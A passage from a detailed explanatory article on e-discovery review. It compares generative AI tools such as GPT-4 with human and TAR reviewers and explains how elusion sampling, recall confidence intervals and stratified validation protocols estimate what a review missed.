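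Cormack and Grossman have an interest in the result, because they developed CAL and S-CAL and have argued for TAR since 2011. They acknowledge that their evidence comes from one matter, one contract team and one attempt at writing a prompt. They also warn that the opioid litigation received so much publicity that the results may not carry over to an ordinary dispute. A language model's training data may well include material about the opioid cases, but it would contain nothing about the refrigeration maker's compressors.

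The Redgrave authors do not appear to have published a reply.

### GPT-4 in a live lawsuit

Two other tests used documents from lawyers' own cases. In *Beyond the Bar*, Omrani and colleagues compared GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo with the contract lawyers who did the first-level review in an ongoing US lawsuit. Those lawyers had labelled 118,534 documents, with the usual quality control. The researchers gave the models parts of the review protocol that senior lawyers had written at the start, but did not tune the prompt to the case or include the later guidance that the contract lawyers received. Senior lawyers on the case then decided the correct labels for a sample of 547 documents, some of which were not among the 118,534.

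| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| First-level reviewers | 55% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89% | 61% |

GPT-4 reached 96% recall partly by flagging many documents. The sample counts imply that it flagged about 72% of the collection and that about 45% was responsive. Picking 72% of the documents at random would have given about 72% recall and 45% precision. GPT-4 did clearly better than that, but it would have let lawyers skip only a little over a quarter of the documents. Ahmadia and colleagues quote a 2025 magazine article that cites early studies in which generative AI found over 95% of relevant documents, but such a figure means little without the precision or the number of documents flagged.

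The human score is also uncertain. The senior lawyers could see both the contract lawyers' labels and GPT-4's output when they decided which was right. Omrani and colleagues defend this by arguing that senior lawyers work this way in practice, since they have to settle disagreements and sign off on the result. But GPT-4's reasons could have influenced the decisions used to judge it.

The effect could be large because each sampled document represented many others. The senior lawyers examined 90 documents that the contract lawyers had rejected and GPT-4 had flagged, and they sided with GPT-4 on 38. Documents of this kind made up nearly half the collection, so those 38 represent about 23,000 documents in the estimate. If GPT-4's output had wrongly persuaded the senior lawyers in half of the 38 cases, the contract lawyers' true recall would have been about 70%, not the estimated 55%. Nobody knows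 whether this happened, and the researchers give no confidence intervals.

Seven of the eleven researchers worked at Relativity and the other four at Redgrave Data, and their work was part of developing a commercial product. Relativity, which promotes *Beyond the Bar* on its website, says the test evaluated early versions of aiR for Review. The researchers stress that low recall at first-level review doesn't mean the final production was inadequate, because further checks followed.

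### A regulator's subpoena

The second test came from a closed matter in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena. Keeling, Mangum and colleagues describe it in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*. They wanted to provide the kind of evidence that had helped TAR win acceptance in court. All four authors work at Redgrave, and they ran the test with the client and an e-discovery vendor. Their full article appears in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's conference collection, *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026).

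They based the prompt on the original review protocol and revised it after testing it on two batches of 50 documents. aiR for Review, which ran on GPT-4o at the time, labelled a sample of 1,600 documents, mostly emails and attachments. Two lawyers who had led the original review split the sample between them and decided the correct label for each document.

| AI's label | Documents | Responsive according to the lawyers |
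|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 554 | 469 |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 |
| Not responsive | 600 | 10 |
| Junk | 62 | 2 |
| Error | 16 | 9 |
| **Total** | **1,600** | **559** |

If only the documents labeled "responsive" count, recall is 83.9% and precision is 84.7%. An excerpt that Keeling and colleagues released before publication gave recall as 89%, so anyone citing the study should check which version the figure comes from. Adding all the borderline documents raises recall to 96.2% but lowers precision to 58.4%. Under the compromise described earlier, lawyers would read the 368 borderline documents and keep only the responsive ones. If they made no mistakes, recall would still be 96.2% and precision would be about 86%.

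The two lawyers who set the correct labels had earlier settled disagreements between the AI and the original reviewers. The team used the lawyers' explanations to refine the prompt, so it may have fitted their view of the case better than another lawyer's. The paper says the lawyers were asked not to defer to the AI or to the original labels, but it doesn't describe their review as blind. It also concludes that the AI matched the original reviewers in finding responsive documents and made fewer false positives, but it doesn't give those reviewers' recall and precision on the sample, so the claim is hard to check.

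The test left out about 6% of the documents because they had no readable text, or too little or too much. aiR for Review also has trouble when the answer is outside the document's text. According to Relativity's help page, *aiR for Review*, the model reads each document independently, while a person can read an email and its attachment together. In the subpoena matter, the AI could not connect the company's working papers to the separate cover pages that explained them. It also could not tell which boxes were ticked on a checklist, because the extracted text did not record the ticks.

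### Why precision varies between collections

Precision was higher in the subpoena matter (58%) than in the opioid study (29%), counting borderline documents as flagged in both. But 35% of the subpoena sample was responsive, compared with 7.3% of the opioid sample. When a larger share of a collection is irrelevant, a tool with the same error rates will raise more false alarms for each responsive document it finds.

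In the subpoena matter, the AI flagged 96% of the responsive documents and 37% of the irrelevant ones. At those rates, in a set of 1,000 documents with only 73 responsive, it would have flagged about 70 responsive documents and 342 irrelevant ones, for a precision of 17%. So the AI in the opioid study was better at leaving out irrelevant documents, even though its precision was lower than the AI's actual precision in the subpoena matter.

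Keeling defends the opioid result by saying that precision tends to fall when responsive documents are rare. Cormack and Grossman reply that the TAR teams in the 2009 tests achieved at least 67% precision with far fewer responsive documents. Those results show that high precision is possible in such a collection, but only with a much lower false-alarm rate than the AI had in either study. The refrigeration maker's lawyers therefore have a reason not to rely on a precision figure from another case.

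### What "accurate" means when lawyers disagree

All these figures depend on someone's view of which documents are responsive. In the refrigeration case, suppose a customer writes in 2023 that her unit has become noisy. One lawyer thinks the noise means the compressor is failing and marks the email responsive. Another marks it not responsive because the customer never mentions a failure. Both readings of the request are defensible. A tired reviewer might also mark it not responsive because he missed the sentence about the noise. His mistake and the second lawyer's judgement produce the same label, so a test that only compares labels can't distinguish them.

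Researchers often measure disagreement by overlap, also known as the Jaccard index:

overlap = documents both reviewers marked responsive ÷ documents at least one of them marked responsive

An overlap of 1 means that the reviewers picked exactly the same documents. The overlap between the Redgrave expert and the contract team was 0.322. The published percentages imply that, of the 1,000 sampled documents, 149 were marked responsive by at least one of them and 48 by both. They agreed that the other 851 were not responsive, so they gave the same label to about 90% of the sample. Overlap is much lower because it excludes those 851 documents.

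Cormack and Grossman set their own overlap figures for the opioid study beside some from earlier research.

| Labels compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Merger documents: original reviewers and each of two new teams | 0.16 |
| Retired analysts: a primary assessor and each of two others | 0.30 and 0.35 |
| Opioid study: expert and contract team | 0.32 |
| Opioid study: expert and S-CAL | 0.36 |
| Opioid study: expert and AI, looser cutoff | 0.28 |
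| Opioid study: expert and AI, stricter cutoff | 0.42 |
| A state archivist and his own labels from another time, on three questions | 0.60 to 0.81 |

S-CAL agreed with the expert slightly more than the contract reviewers who trained it did, probably because it learned the general pattern in their labels without repeating each reviewer's mistakes. At its stricter cutoff, generative AI agreed with the expert more than either S-CAL or the contract team did. Cormack and Grossman say little about this result. It favours generative AI but is not decisive, because overlap with the expert changes with the cutoff and the sample contains few responsive documents.

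Because qualified people's labels can overlap so little, a competent reviewer can have low recall when measured against another's labels. Suppose two lawyers each mark 100 documents responsive and their overlap is 0.35, which means they have about 52 documents in common. Measured against either lawyer's labels, the other's recall is about 52%. With an overlap of 0.60, it is 75%. On one of his three questions, the archivist would therefore have had a recall of only about 75% against his own earlier labels, assuming he marked the same number of documents each time. A tool can achieve higher recall than this by flagging more documents, as the AI did in the opioid study, so recall alone doesn't show that its labels match the expert's.

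The Redgrave expert changed ten of his labels after reading the AI's reasons. Cameron calculates that if those changes were correct, the expert had missed 10 of 83 responsive documents, or about 12%, on his first reading.

Cormack and Grossman argue that independent relevance judgements, even imperfect ones, can be used to compare tools that perform the same task. If the lawyer judging the documents reads a request narrowly, the measured precision of both tools will usually fall, but the better tool may still score higher. The comparison becomes unreliable if one tool's instructions come from someone who shares that lawyer's reading. They worry that this happened in the opioid study.

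When a party prepares a production, the most practical standard of accuracy is the considered judgement of the lawyers responsible. They decide how to read the request and have to defend that reading if the other side objects. An AI that follows their reading closely is accurate for the purposes of that case, even if another firm would have read the request differently.

One lawyer's opinion is not enough to support a general claim that AI is more accurate than people. Researchers could ask several experts to label the same documents independently and without seeing the AI's answers, then check whether the AI disagrees with the experts more than the experts disagree among themselves. The Redgrave study relied on one expert, and the two lawyers in the subpoena matter labelled different documents. Omrani and colleagues report no measure of agreement among their senior lawyers. None of the three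 studies can therefore show how well a second expert would have scored on the same test.

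## How does a sample of unflagged documents show what the AI missed?

The refrigeration maker's lawyers read a random sample of the 325,000 documents that the AI marked "not responsive" to estimate how many are actually responsive. Published accuracy figures don't measure what the AI missed in their own case. If 3% of the sample is responsive, about 3% of the whole set probably is too. That share is called elusion, and the lawyers can use it to estimate recall.

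A federal court in Illinois explained this sampling method in its 2018 decision in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al*. The court said the "null set" can be the documents that a search did not return or those that a review rejected. Lawyers can therefore test a keyword search in the same way as an AI tool.

### From the sample to recall

The maker's lawyers first save a list of the 325,000 documents they are testing, before anyone reads the sample, so that later changes to the labels don't alter the set. Relativity's *Review validation statistics* describes software that similarly keeps each document in its original group until the test is over. The list doesn't include the 700,000 documents that the maker's filters removed before the AI review, so the lawyers would have to sample those separately.

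Next, software draws 1,500 documents at random, with every document on the list equally likely to be chosen. The lawyers have to label all of them, including any that are long or barely legible. Skipping documents makes the sample less random, so Relativity counts each skipped document against the review.

Lawyers who know the case then read the sample, using the definition of "responsive" in the AI's prompt. They should not see the AI's labels or reasons. Even without these, they can work out that the AI rejected every document if the batch contains only unflagged ones. Mixing in some flagged documents prevents this, although the readers can still make ordinary mistakes.

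Suppose they find 45 responsive documents:

elusion = responsive documents in sample ÷ documents in sample = 45 ÷ 1,500 = 3%

missed documents = elusion × unflagged documents = 3% × 325,000 = 9,750

To calculate recall, the lawyers also need to know how many responsive documents the review found. In the design where the AI's clear labels are final, they read 1,000 of the 60,000 flagged documents. If 800 of those are responsive, the flagged set contains about 48,000 responsive documents. If the lawyers also kept 4,000 of the 15,000 borderline documents, the review found about 52,000 in total.

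recall = found ÷ (found + missed) = 52,000 ÷ 61,750 = 84%

Another random sample might have contained 38 or 52 responsive documents instead of 45. The 95% confidence interval for elusion runs from about 2.2% to 4.0%, which means roughly 7,200 to 13,000 missed documents. Recall would be about 88% at the low end of that range and 80% at the high end.

### Why 5% elusion can mean 55% recall

In the earlier example of a million documents, a review with an elusion of 5% had a recall of only 55%. The share of responsive documents that a review misses is:

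share missed = elusion × unflagged documents ÷ all responsive documents

An elusion of 5% means that 45,000 of the 900,000 unflagged documents were responsive. The review therefore missed 45% of the 100,000 responsive documents. This share is nine times the elusion because there were nine times as many unflagged documents as responsive ones. Even if all 100,000 flagged documents had been responsive, recall would have been only 69% (100,000 ÷ 145,000) at the same elusion.

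Lawyers can also work backwards from the recall they want. If they have found 55,000 responsive documents and want 80% recall, they can miss at most 13,750, which is an elusion of about 1.5%. A target such as "elusion below 5%" is little help in judging recall unless the team also knows how many responsive documents it found.

### When responsive documents are rare

Ahmadia and colleagues give an example in which even a large sample leaves recall very uncertain. An initial sample suggests that 10,000 of 500,000 documents (2%) are responsive. The review flags 8,500 documents and leaves 491,500 unflagged. Lawyers read 1,500 of the unflagged documents and find 10 responsive ones, so elusion is 0.67%, with a 95% interval of about 0.35% to 1.2%. Across all the unflagged documents, that is roughly 3,280 missed documents, with a range of 1,720 to 5,900.

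To convert this to recall, Ahmadia and colleagues fix the total number of responsive documents at 10,000 and subtract the missed ones. That leaves about 6,720 found documents, for a recall of 67% (range 41% to 83%). The table compares their method with one that instead fixes the number of found documents at 6,720.

| Missed documents | Recall if the total is fixed at 10,000 | Recall if the number found is fixed at 6,720 |
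|---|---|---|
| 1,720 | 83% | 80% |
| 3,280 | 67% | 67% |
| 5,900 | 41% | 53% |

If the total number of responsive documents is fixed, each additional missed document means one fewer responsive document in the flagged set. If the review missed 5,900, only 4,100 of the 8,500 flagged documents could be responsive, a precision of 48%. If it missed 1,720, precision would have to be 97%. The lawyers can rule out at least one of these possibilities by reading some of the flagged documents. If they have read them all and counted 6,720 responsive ones, the range of 53% to 80% is better to report. Reading a random 500 instead would move each end of that range by only about a percentage point.

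The total of 10,000 is also an estimate. If it came from a sample of 1,000 documents that contained 20 responsive ones, the true total could plausibly be from about 6,000 to 15,000. The range of 41% to 83% does not account for this uncertainty.

Even the narrower range is 27 points wide, because the lawyers found only ten responsive documents among the 1,500 they read. Ahmadia and colleagues advise reporting such a range openly and explaining that it is wide because responsive documents are rare. Whether to pay for a larger sample depends on what is at stake in the case.

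### How many documents to read

The usual formula for the size of a random sample from a large set is:

sample size = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

Here p is the proportion the lawyers expect to find, e is the margin of error they will accept, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. People who don't know what proportion to expect use 50%, which gives the largest sample. At 50%, a margin of five percentage points requires 385 documents, and a margin of two points requires about 2,400.

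These numbers are so common in e-discovery that people use them without considering what they are estimating. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that "±5% at a 95% confidence level" usually just means a random sample of 385 documents, and that it would be better to say so. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on 2,399, the sample size for estimating elusion within two percentage points. The number even became part of a rule of thumb that a team should stop a review after reading 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for each responsive document found.

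A margin of two percentage points is far too wide when elusion is below 1%. In the example from Ahmadia and colleagues, 2% of the unflagged set is 9,830 documents, almost as many as all the responsive documents in the collection. The actual margin shrinks when the proportion is small, but the lawyers still need to choose a margin that suits their case. To estimate an elusion of 0.67% to within 0.2 points, they would have to read about 6,400 documents. With 6,720 documents found, recall would then be between about 61% and 75%. Halving the width of the range would therefore require reading more than four times as many documents.

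The figure of 385 is even more misleading when lawyers use a sample of the whole collection to estimate recall. Recall is a share of the responsive documents, so only the responsive documents in the sample count towards it. As Ahmadia and colleagues point out, a margin of five points requires 385 *responsive* documents. The number of documents the lawyers must read to find that many depends on richness:

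| Richness | Documents to read to find about 385 responsive ones |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1,540 |
| 10% | 3,850 |
| 2% | 19,250 |

If the lawyers expect recall of about 80% instead of 50%, they need only 246 responsive documents, but at 2% richness they would still have to read 12,300 documents to find them. Ahmadia and colleagues say that samples of 1,000 to 3,000 documents "or more" are necessary when richness is below 10%. At 2% richness, a sample of 3,000 would contain only about 60 responsive documents, so the margin around a recall of 80% would be about ten percentage points.

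They also suggest wording for a report to the other side, in which a sample of 1,200 documents gives a recall of 78% and an interval of 74% to 82%. An interval that narrow needs about 410 responsive documents in the sample, so a team could honestly report it only if about a third of its collection were responsive.

### Calculating the interval

The simplest confidence interval extends the same distance above and below the estimate. For 10 responsive documents in 1,500, this gives an elusion of about 0.25% to 1.08%. The upper limit is below the 1.2% that Ahmadia and colleagues report, so the simple method understates how many documents the review may have missed.

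Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, tested nine methods of calculating confidence intervals for recall on simulated reviews. In simulations modelled on e-discovery, the simple method's 95% intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time. The simple method can also give impossible results, such as an upper limit of 107% for one team in the 2009 TREC tests whose estimated recall was 78%.

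The method Webber recommends treats the flagged and unflagged sets separately. It uses the sample from each set to work out how likely each possible number of responsive documents is. A computer then picks a number for each set according to those likelihoods, calculates recall, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. In the same simulations, these intervals contained the true recall 95% of the time. For the TREC team, the method gave a range of 45% to 93%.

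A small sample can also bias the recall estimate upwards. In one of Webber's examples, a review finds 1,000 responsive documents and misses 3,000 among 100,000 unflagged documents, so true recall is 25%. If lawyers repeatedly sampled 100 flagged and 100 unflagged documents, their estimates would average 31%. Sometimes the unflagged sample would contain no responsive documents, and they would estimate recall at 100%. Webber warns that people who test their own work therefore have an incentive to keep the sample small.

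### When the sample contains no responsive documents

In that example, elusion is 3%, so each randomly drawn unflagged document has a 97% chance of being irrelevant. The chance that all 100 are irrelevant is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%.

The rule of three generalises this result. If elusion is p, the chance of drawing n documents without finding a responsive one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest elusion that is still reasonably compatible with an empty sample, set that chance at 5%:

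(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a random sample of n unflagged documents contains no relevant ones, lawyers can be 95% confident that elusion, the share of unflagged documents that are relevant, is no more than 3 ÷ n. If elusion were higher, they would draw such a sample less than 5% of the time. The limit is 2% for a sample of 150 documents and 1% for a sample of 300.

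The lawyers still have to convert the limit to recall. Suppose those in the low-richness example had read 300 unflagged documents and found nothing. Elusion could then be as high as 1%, or 4,915 missed documents, and recall could be as low as 58%. If they had read 1,500 and found nothing, the limit would be 0.2%, or 983 documents, and recall would be at least 87%.

### Three ways to draw the sample

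Lawyers can sample only the unflagged documents (an elusion sample), the whole collection, or several groups separately. An elusion sample works well if the lawyers have a reliable count of the responsive documents they found, but it doesn't test that count.

A simple random sample of the whole collection contains flagged and unflagged documents in about the same proportions as the collection. Estimated recall is the share of the sample's responsive documents that the review had found. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend this design for most cases because it is easy to explain and tests all the labels, whether a person or the AI assigned them. In the maker's case, 1,500 documents drawn from all 400,000 would include about 230 responsive ones. If estimated recall were 84%, the interval would be about 79% to 88%, almost as narrow as the elusion sample's.

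The design is less useful when responsive documents are rare. In the collection with 2% richness, a sample of 1,500 would contain about 30 responsive documents, and the interval for recall would be about 49% to 81%. Only about 26 of the sampled documents would be flagged, too few to estimate precision well.

In a stratified sample, the lawyers divide the collection into groups, called strata, and decide how many documents to read from each. They scale up each group's results and then add them together. Webber found that taking about 20% of the sample from the flagged documents and 80% from the unflagged ones gives close to the narrowest interval for recall in a range of situations, though it makes the estimate of precision less accurate.

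Stratifying doesn't always make the recall estimate much more certain. A simple random sample of 3,000 documents from the 2% collection gives an interval of about 54% to 77%. A stratified sample of 500 flagged and 2,500 unflagged documents gives about 56% to 78%. The stratified sample gives a much better estimate of precision, though, because it contains 500 flagged documents instead of about 50. If the lawyers also separate documents that people rejected from those that software rejected, they can see whether people or software caused the misses.

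### The Broiler Chicken protocol

The best-known stratified design comes from *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. Maura Grossman, whose research with Cormack appears in the previous section, drafted it as special master, a specialist whom the court appoints to help manage a case. The order divides the documents into three groups when a party uses TAR:

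- documents that the review identified as responsive, from which the party samples 500;
- documents that a person read and marked not responsive, from which it samples 500;
- documents that TAR excluded without anyone reading them, from which it samples 2,000.

The party mixes the 3,000 documents and removes any sign of which group they came from or how anyone had labelled them. A lawyer who knows the case, and who may have worked on the original review, then labels them all. The party must give the other side the results, along with any responsive, unprivileged documents in the sample that it had not already produced or set aside for production.

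If people have read every document, there is no third group, and the party samples 2,500 of the documents they rejected. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* similarly objects to the idea that TAR needs testing but keyword searches and human review do not.

Douglas Forrest's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, shows why the middle group matters. In his hypothetical review of five million documents, the lawyers use the Broiler Chicken sample sizes.

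| Group | Documents | Sample | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People marked responsive | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| People marked not responsive | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| TAR excluded | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |
| **Total** | **5,000,000** | **3,000** | **690** | **605,000** |

A team that sampled only the last group would estimate recall as 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. This estimate assumes that people correctly labelled every document they read. Recall calculated from all three groups is 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%.

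Forrest works for an e-discovery company and has advised plaintiffs' lawyers, who usually want the other side to test more thoroughly. His example is also extreme, because 40% of the documents that people rejected are responsive. If the figure were 5%, recall would be about 66%, still ten points below the estimate from the elusion sample alone.

He also cites a 2024 study by O'Halloran, Grossman, Cormack and others, which compared the two calculations in a real review of 169,000 documents. In the five instances he lists, the elusion-only calculation gave a recall 16 to 36 points higher than the stratified one. Grossman was comparing her own protocol with an alternative, but the gap follows from the arithmetic. Relativity says its validation tool assumes earlier human labels are correct, and it recommends separate checks for human error.

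The middle group affects recall less when people reject few documents. In the maker's case, it is the 11,000 borderline documents that the lawyers marked not responsive. If 50 in a sample of 500 of these were responsive, the lawyers would have missed about 1,100 more documents, and recall would fall only from 84% to 83%. In a filtered review, where people can reject any document the AI flagged, the group would be larger and could lower recall more.

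Another federal court used a simpler design in *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020). It put all the documents marked not responsive into one group, whether a person or software had rejected them. The party first reads 300 documents from the responsive group, then calculates how many it must read from the other group to estimate recall within three percentage points, up to a limit of 2,500. In the low-richness example from Ahmadia and colleagues, reading 2,500 documents would give a margin of roughly ten points, so the party would reach the limit without meeting the three-point target.

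Courts have since returned to the three-group version. Forrest reports that the court in the Uber sexual assault litigation rejected an elusion-only test in 2024 and required samples of the same sizes as in Broiler Chicken. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute* (2025) reports that Express Scripts, in the insulin pricing litigation, wanted to leave documents that had gone through quality control out of its validation sample. The judge worried that this would make the recall calculation opaque and ordered the Broiler Chicken method. But the *Joint Status Report* (2026) from litigation involving the company Zelis shows that the parties there were still disputing how to validate TAR in July 2026.

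### When the sample fails

Before drawing the sample, the team should decide what result would count as a failure, for example by setting a maximum number of responsive documents. In an example from ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size appropriate for TAR*, lawyers who read 1,078 unflagged documents and find no more than seven responsive ones can be 95% confident that elusion is below 1.33%. In the maker's case, that would mean the AI missed at most about 4,300 documents and recall was at least 92%.

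The Broiler Chicken order is more flexible. It describes a recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review but does not make that range a pass mark. The parties also consider what the missed documents contain, since one new email about the heat test could matter more than forty copies of a newsletter. If the rejected groups still contain a substantial number of responsive documents that are neither marginal nor duplicates, the party continues the review and repeats the validation as needed. If the parties cannot agree, the special master decides.

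Sometimes the sample is too small to show whether a team has reached its target, as when the target is 75% recall and the interval runs from 53% to 80%. The team can then read more randomly drawn documents and combine them with the first sample. It should not discard a disappointing sample and keep drawing new ones until one passes, because one probably will eventually pass by chance.

If the review has clearly fallen short, the lawyers look for a pattern in the missed documents. Suppose the maker wanted 90% recall and got 84%, with an interval of 80% to 88%. Of the 45 missed documents in the sample, 30 are reports from service technicians, who write "the unit" instead of "the compressor". The unflagged set contains 20,000 such reports. Reading them all would take about 400 hours at 50 documents an hour. If the lawyers found 6,000 responsive reports among them, estimated recall would rise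 to about 94%. To find as many responsive documents by reading the unflagged set at random, they would have to read about 200,000, which would take 4,000 hours.

They could instead add a sentence about service reports to the prompt and rerun the prompt on the unflagged documents. If the tool gives each document a score, they could lower the cutoff. In a TAR 1.0 review, they could reopen training and add all the documents people have labelled so far. If the misses are mostly in the group people rejected, changing the prompt won't recover them, so the lawyers would have to clarify the instructions and have other reviewers reread those documents.

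After any of these repairs, Ahmadia and colleagues advise validating the affected documents again. The lawyers need a fresh sample, because they used the first one to find and fix the problem.

The team may also conclude that more review would cost too much for what it is likely to find. Ahmadia and colleagues suggest that the parties then discuss accepting the result. They also advise against promising a specific recall figure before the review begins. If a party does promise one, the agreement should let the parties change it for good reason. The judge in the insulin case also declined to set a stopping point in advance, agreeing that it was better to decide "in real time as the process proceeds".

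## When can a reassuring sample be wrong?

A random sample can reveal a missed document only if it covers that document and the reader recognises the document as responsive. The reported elusion can therefore be low even when the review has missed much of the responsive material.

### Mistakes by the people who read the sample

In the low-richness example from Ahmadia and colleagues, the review found about 6,720 responsive documents. A sample of 1,500 of the 491,500 unflagged documents contained ten more, an elusion rate of 0.67%.

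Now suppose that the readers recognise only 70% of the responsive documents in front of them and wrongly mark 1% of the others as responsive:

reported elusion = (70% × 0.67%) + (1% × 99.33%) = 0.47% + 0.99% = 1.46%

In the sample, the readers correctly identify seven responsive documents, miss three, and wrongly mark about 15 irrelevant documents as responsive. The false alarms outnumber the misses, even at a 1% error rate on irrelevant documents, because there are so many of them.

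| Readers of the sample | Reported elusion | Estimated missed documents | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make no mistakes | 0.67% | 3,300 | 67% |
| Recognise 70%, wrongly mark 1% | 1.46% | 7,200 | 48% |
| Recognise 70%, wrongly mark none | 0.47% | 2,300 | 74% |

Missed documents make the review look better than it is, as in the last row, so nobody has a reason to investigate. False alarms make it look worse, which costs the client money.

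A recognition rate of 70% is not especially pessimistic. Cormack and Grossman report that the contract reviewers in the opioid study recognised only 66% of what the expert considered responsive. In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, they write that they would expect recall and precision of about 65% if one expert labelled a whole collection and a second expert judged the result, and about 75% with a majority vote of three experts.

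Grossman and Cormack also compare reviewers who know the earlier labels to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people who knew the answer. They argue that if reviewers know or can guess how the AI labelled a document, nobody can put a limit on the error.

Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a second pass over any disagreements with the original labels. This catches real mistakes, but it can only raise the estimate of recall. Among unflagged documents, the only disagreements are those the reader marked responsive, so every change reduces the count of misses. Every change among flagged documents adds to the count of finds. The second pass never reopens a responsive document that both the AI and the reader overlooked. Lawyers should therefore report recall before and after the second pass.

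To find the shared mistakes, a second lawyer can reread some of the documents that the first marked not responsive, without seeing any labels. The team can also mix in 100 documents that it knows are responsive and count how many the readers recognise. If it knows both error rates, it can correct the estimate:

true elusion = (reported elusion − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recognition rate − false-alarm rate)

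Here that gives (1.46% − 1%) ÷ (70% − 1%), or 0.67%. But when responsive documents are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the result a lot. With a rate of 1.2% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.38%. The known responsive documents may also be easier to recognise than those the AI missed, in which case the 70% recognition rate would be too high. The correction is most useful for showing how far off the estimate could be.

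### Documents removed before the AI review

Suppose a collection contains 100,000 responsive documents. Search terms keep 80% of them, and the AI finds 85% of those:

overall recall = 80% × 85% = 68%

The AI missed 12,000 responsive documents, which lawyers can detect by sampling its unflagged set. The search terms removed another 20,000, which they can't detect this way because those documents were never in the set. However many unflagged documents the lawyers read, their estimate will stay close to 85%.

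People who check the AI's selections can miss further responsive documents. In an example from *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, search terms with 70% recall, a TAR tool with 80% and human review with 75% give an overall recall of 42%. Grossman and Cormack estimate that a tool may need 85% to 95% recall on its own for the whole process to reach 70% to 80%. If the search terms have already excluded 20% of the responsive documents, even a perfect AI can't raise overall recall above 80%.

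Multiplying the stages' recall figures gives overall recall only if each figure is measured on the documents that reached that stage. Using a later stage's recall on the whole collection could give the wrong result, because search terms and AI may miss the same documents. For example, both might miss an email that calls the compressor "the old lady".

The remedy is to sample what the filters removed. In the refrigeration maker's case, that is 700,000 documents. The review found about 52,000 responsive documents, and the elusion sample suggested that the AI missed 9,750, for a recall of 84%. Suppose lawyers now read 1,500 of the 700,000 and find 30 responsive ones, or 2%. The filters would have removed about 14,000 responsive documents:

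overall recall = 52,000 ÷ (52,000 + 9,750 + 14,000) = 69%

Allowing only for chance in this new sample, the range is about 64% to 73%. Reading the sample takes 30 hours at 50 documents an hour. The best time to do this is before the AI run, when the team can still easily add a search term. If 18 of the 30 documents use "the unit" and never "compressor", the lawyers know to add "the unit".

### A few emails that decide the case

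Suppose that five emails among the 491,500 unflagged documents prove that the company knew about the fault. Each has a chance of 1,500 ÷ 491,500, or about 0.3%, of being in the sample. The chance that the sample includes at least one is:

1 − (1 − 1,500 ÷ 491,500)⁵ ≈ 1.5%

More than 98 times out of 100, the lawyers would see none of them. They would have to read about 63,600 documents for a 50% chance of drawing one, and about 221,500 for a 95% chance.

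Finding the five would hardly change the measured recall either, adding only 0.05 percentage points because the collection has about 10,000 responsive documents. An email about the heat test counts as much toward recall as a delivery note for the same compressor, so two productions can both have 67% recall even if only one contains the emails that decide the case.

Targeted searches can find such documents because the lawyers use what they know about the case. They might read every unflagged email between the chief engineer and the head of production in the month around the heat test. If there are 600, reading them takes 12 hours, and the lawyers will see all five documents if they are among those emails.

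Forrest, writing for ACEDS, suggests ways the party receiving a production can use AI to look for gaps. The producing party can run the same checks first, looking for periods when one person's emails stop, phrases such as "per my earlier memo" where the memo is missing, and people who appear in relevant emails but whose own files nobody collected.

A review can miss important documents because nobody yet knows what they mean. *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (Roitblat, 2022) gives the example of a bribery case in which "chocolates" was a code word for bribes. Until a lawyer works that out, an email about chocolates also looks irrelevant to whoever reads the sample. After that, a search for the word can find such emails in seconds.

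Targeted searches find only what someone thinks to look for. Because the lawyers didn't choose the documents at random, they can't use the results to estimate elusion. The team should keep these documents separate from the random sample when calculating recall.

### Errors concentrated in one group

An AI tool may do well on most documents but badly on those from one person, in one language or of one file type. A random sample still gives a fair estimate for the whole collection, but that average can hide the problem.

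Suppose the maker's collection includes 500 responsive documents in Spanish. The AI finds 100 of them and leaves the other 400 among 1,000 unflagged Spanish documents. Recall is 20% for the Spanish documents but still about 84% for the whole collection. A sample of 1,500 from the 325,000 unflagged documents would contain about five in Spanish, two of them responsive, and has a 16% chance of containing no responsive Spanish documents. Even if two turned up, they would be easy to overlook among the 45 responsive documents in the sample.

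If the lawyers read 200 of the 1,000 unflagged Spanish documents instead, they would find about 80 responsive ones in four hours. Ahmadia and colleagues suggest grouping a sample by custodian, date range, document type or review method, but only where the team has a specific reason to expect differences. Such reasons include a second language, scanned drawings, spreadsheets and an engineer who writes in abbreviations. For CAL, they also suggest sampling across the whole range of scores to look for blind spots. They note that well-designed tools add some random documents to the queue, so that early decisions don't lead the software to overlook a whole subject.

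If the software puts files that the AI can't read in an "error" group, they may be in neither the flagged nor the unflagged set, and a sample of either set would miss them. In the subpoena test, 9 of the 16 documents that produced errors were responsive. A person should read these files, or at least a sample of them.

Grouping can also make the confidence interval too narrow. Suppose the software draws 500 emails with two attachments each instead of 1,500 separate documents. An email and its attachments often have the same label, so the second and third documents add less information than the first. If the correlation between their labels is 0.5, the 1,500 documents give about as much information as 750 independent ones, and the correct interval is about 1.4 times as wide as the one from the usual formula. Drawing documents individually avoids this, even if the reader opens the rest of the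 family for context.

### Testing until the sample passes

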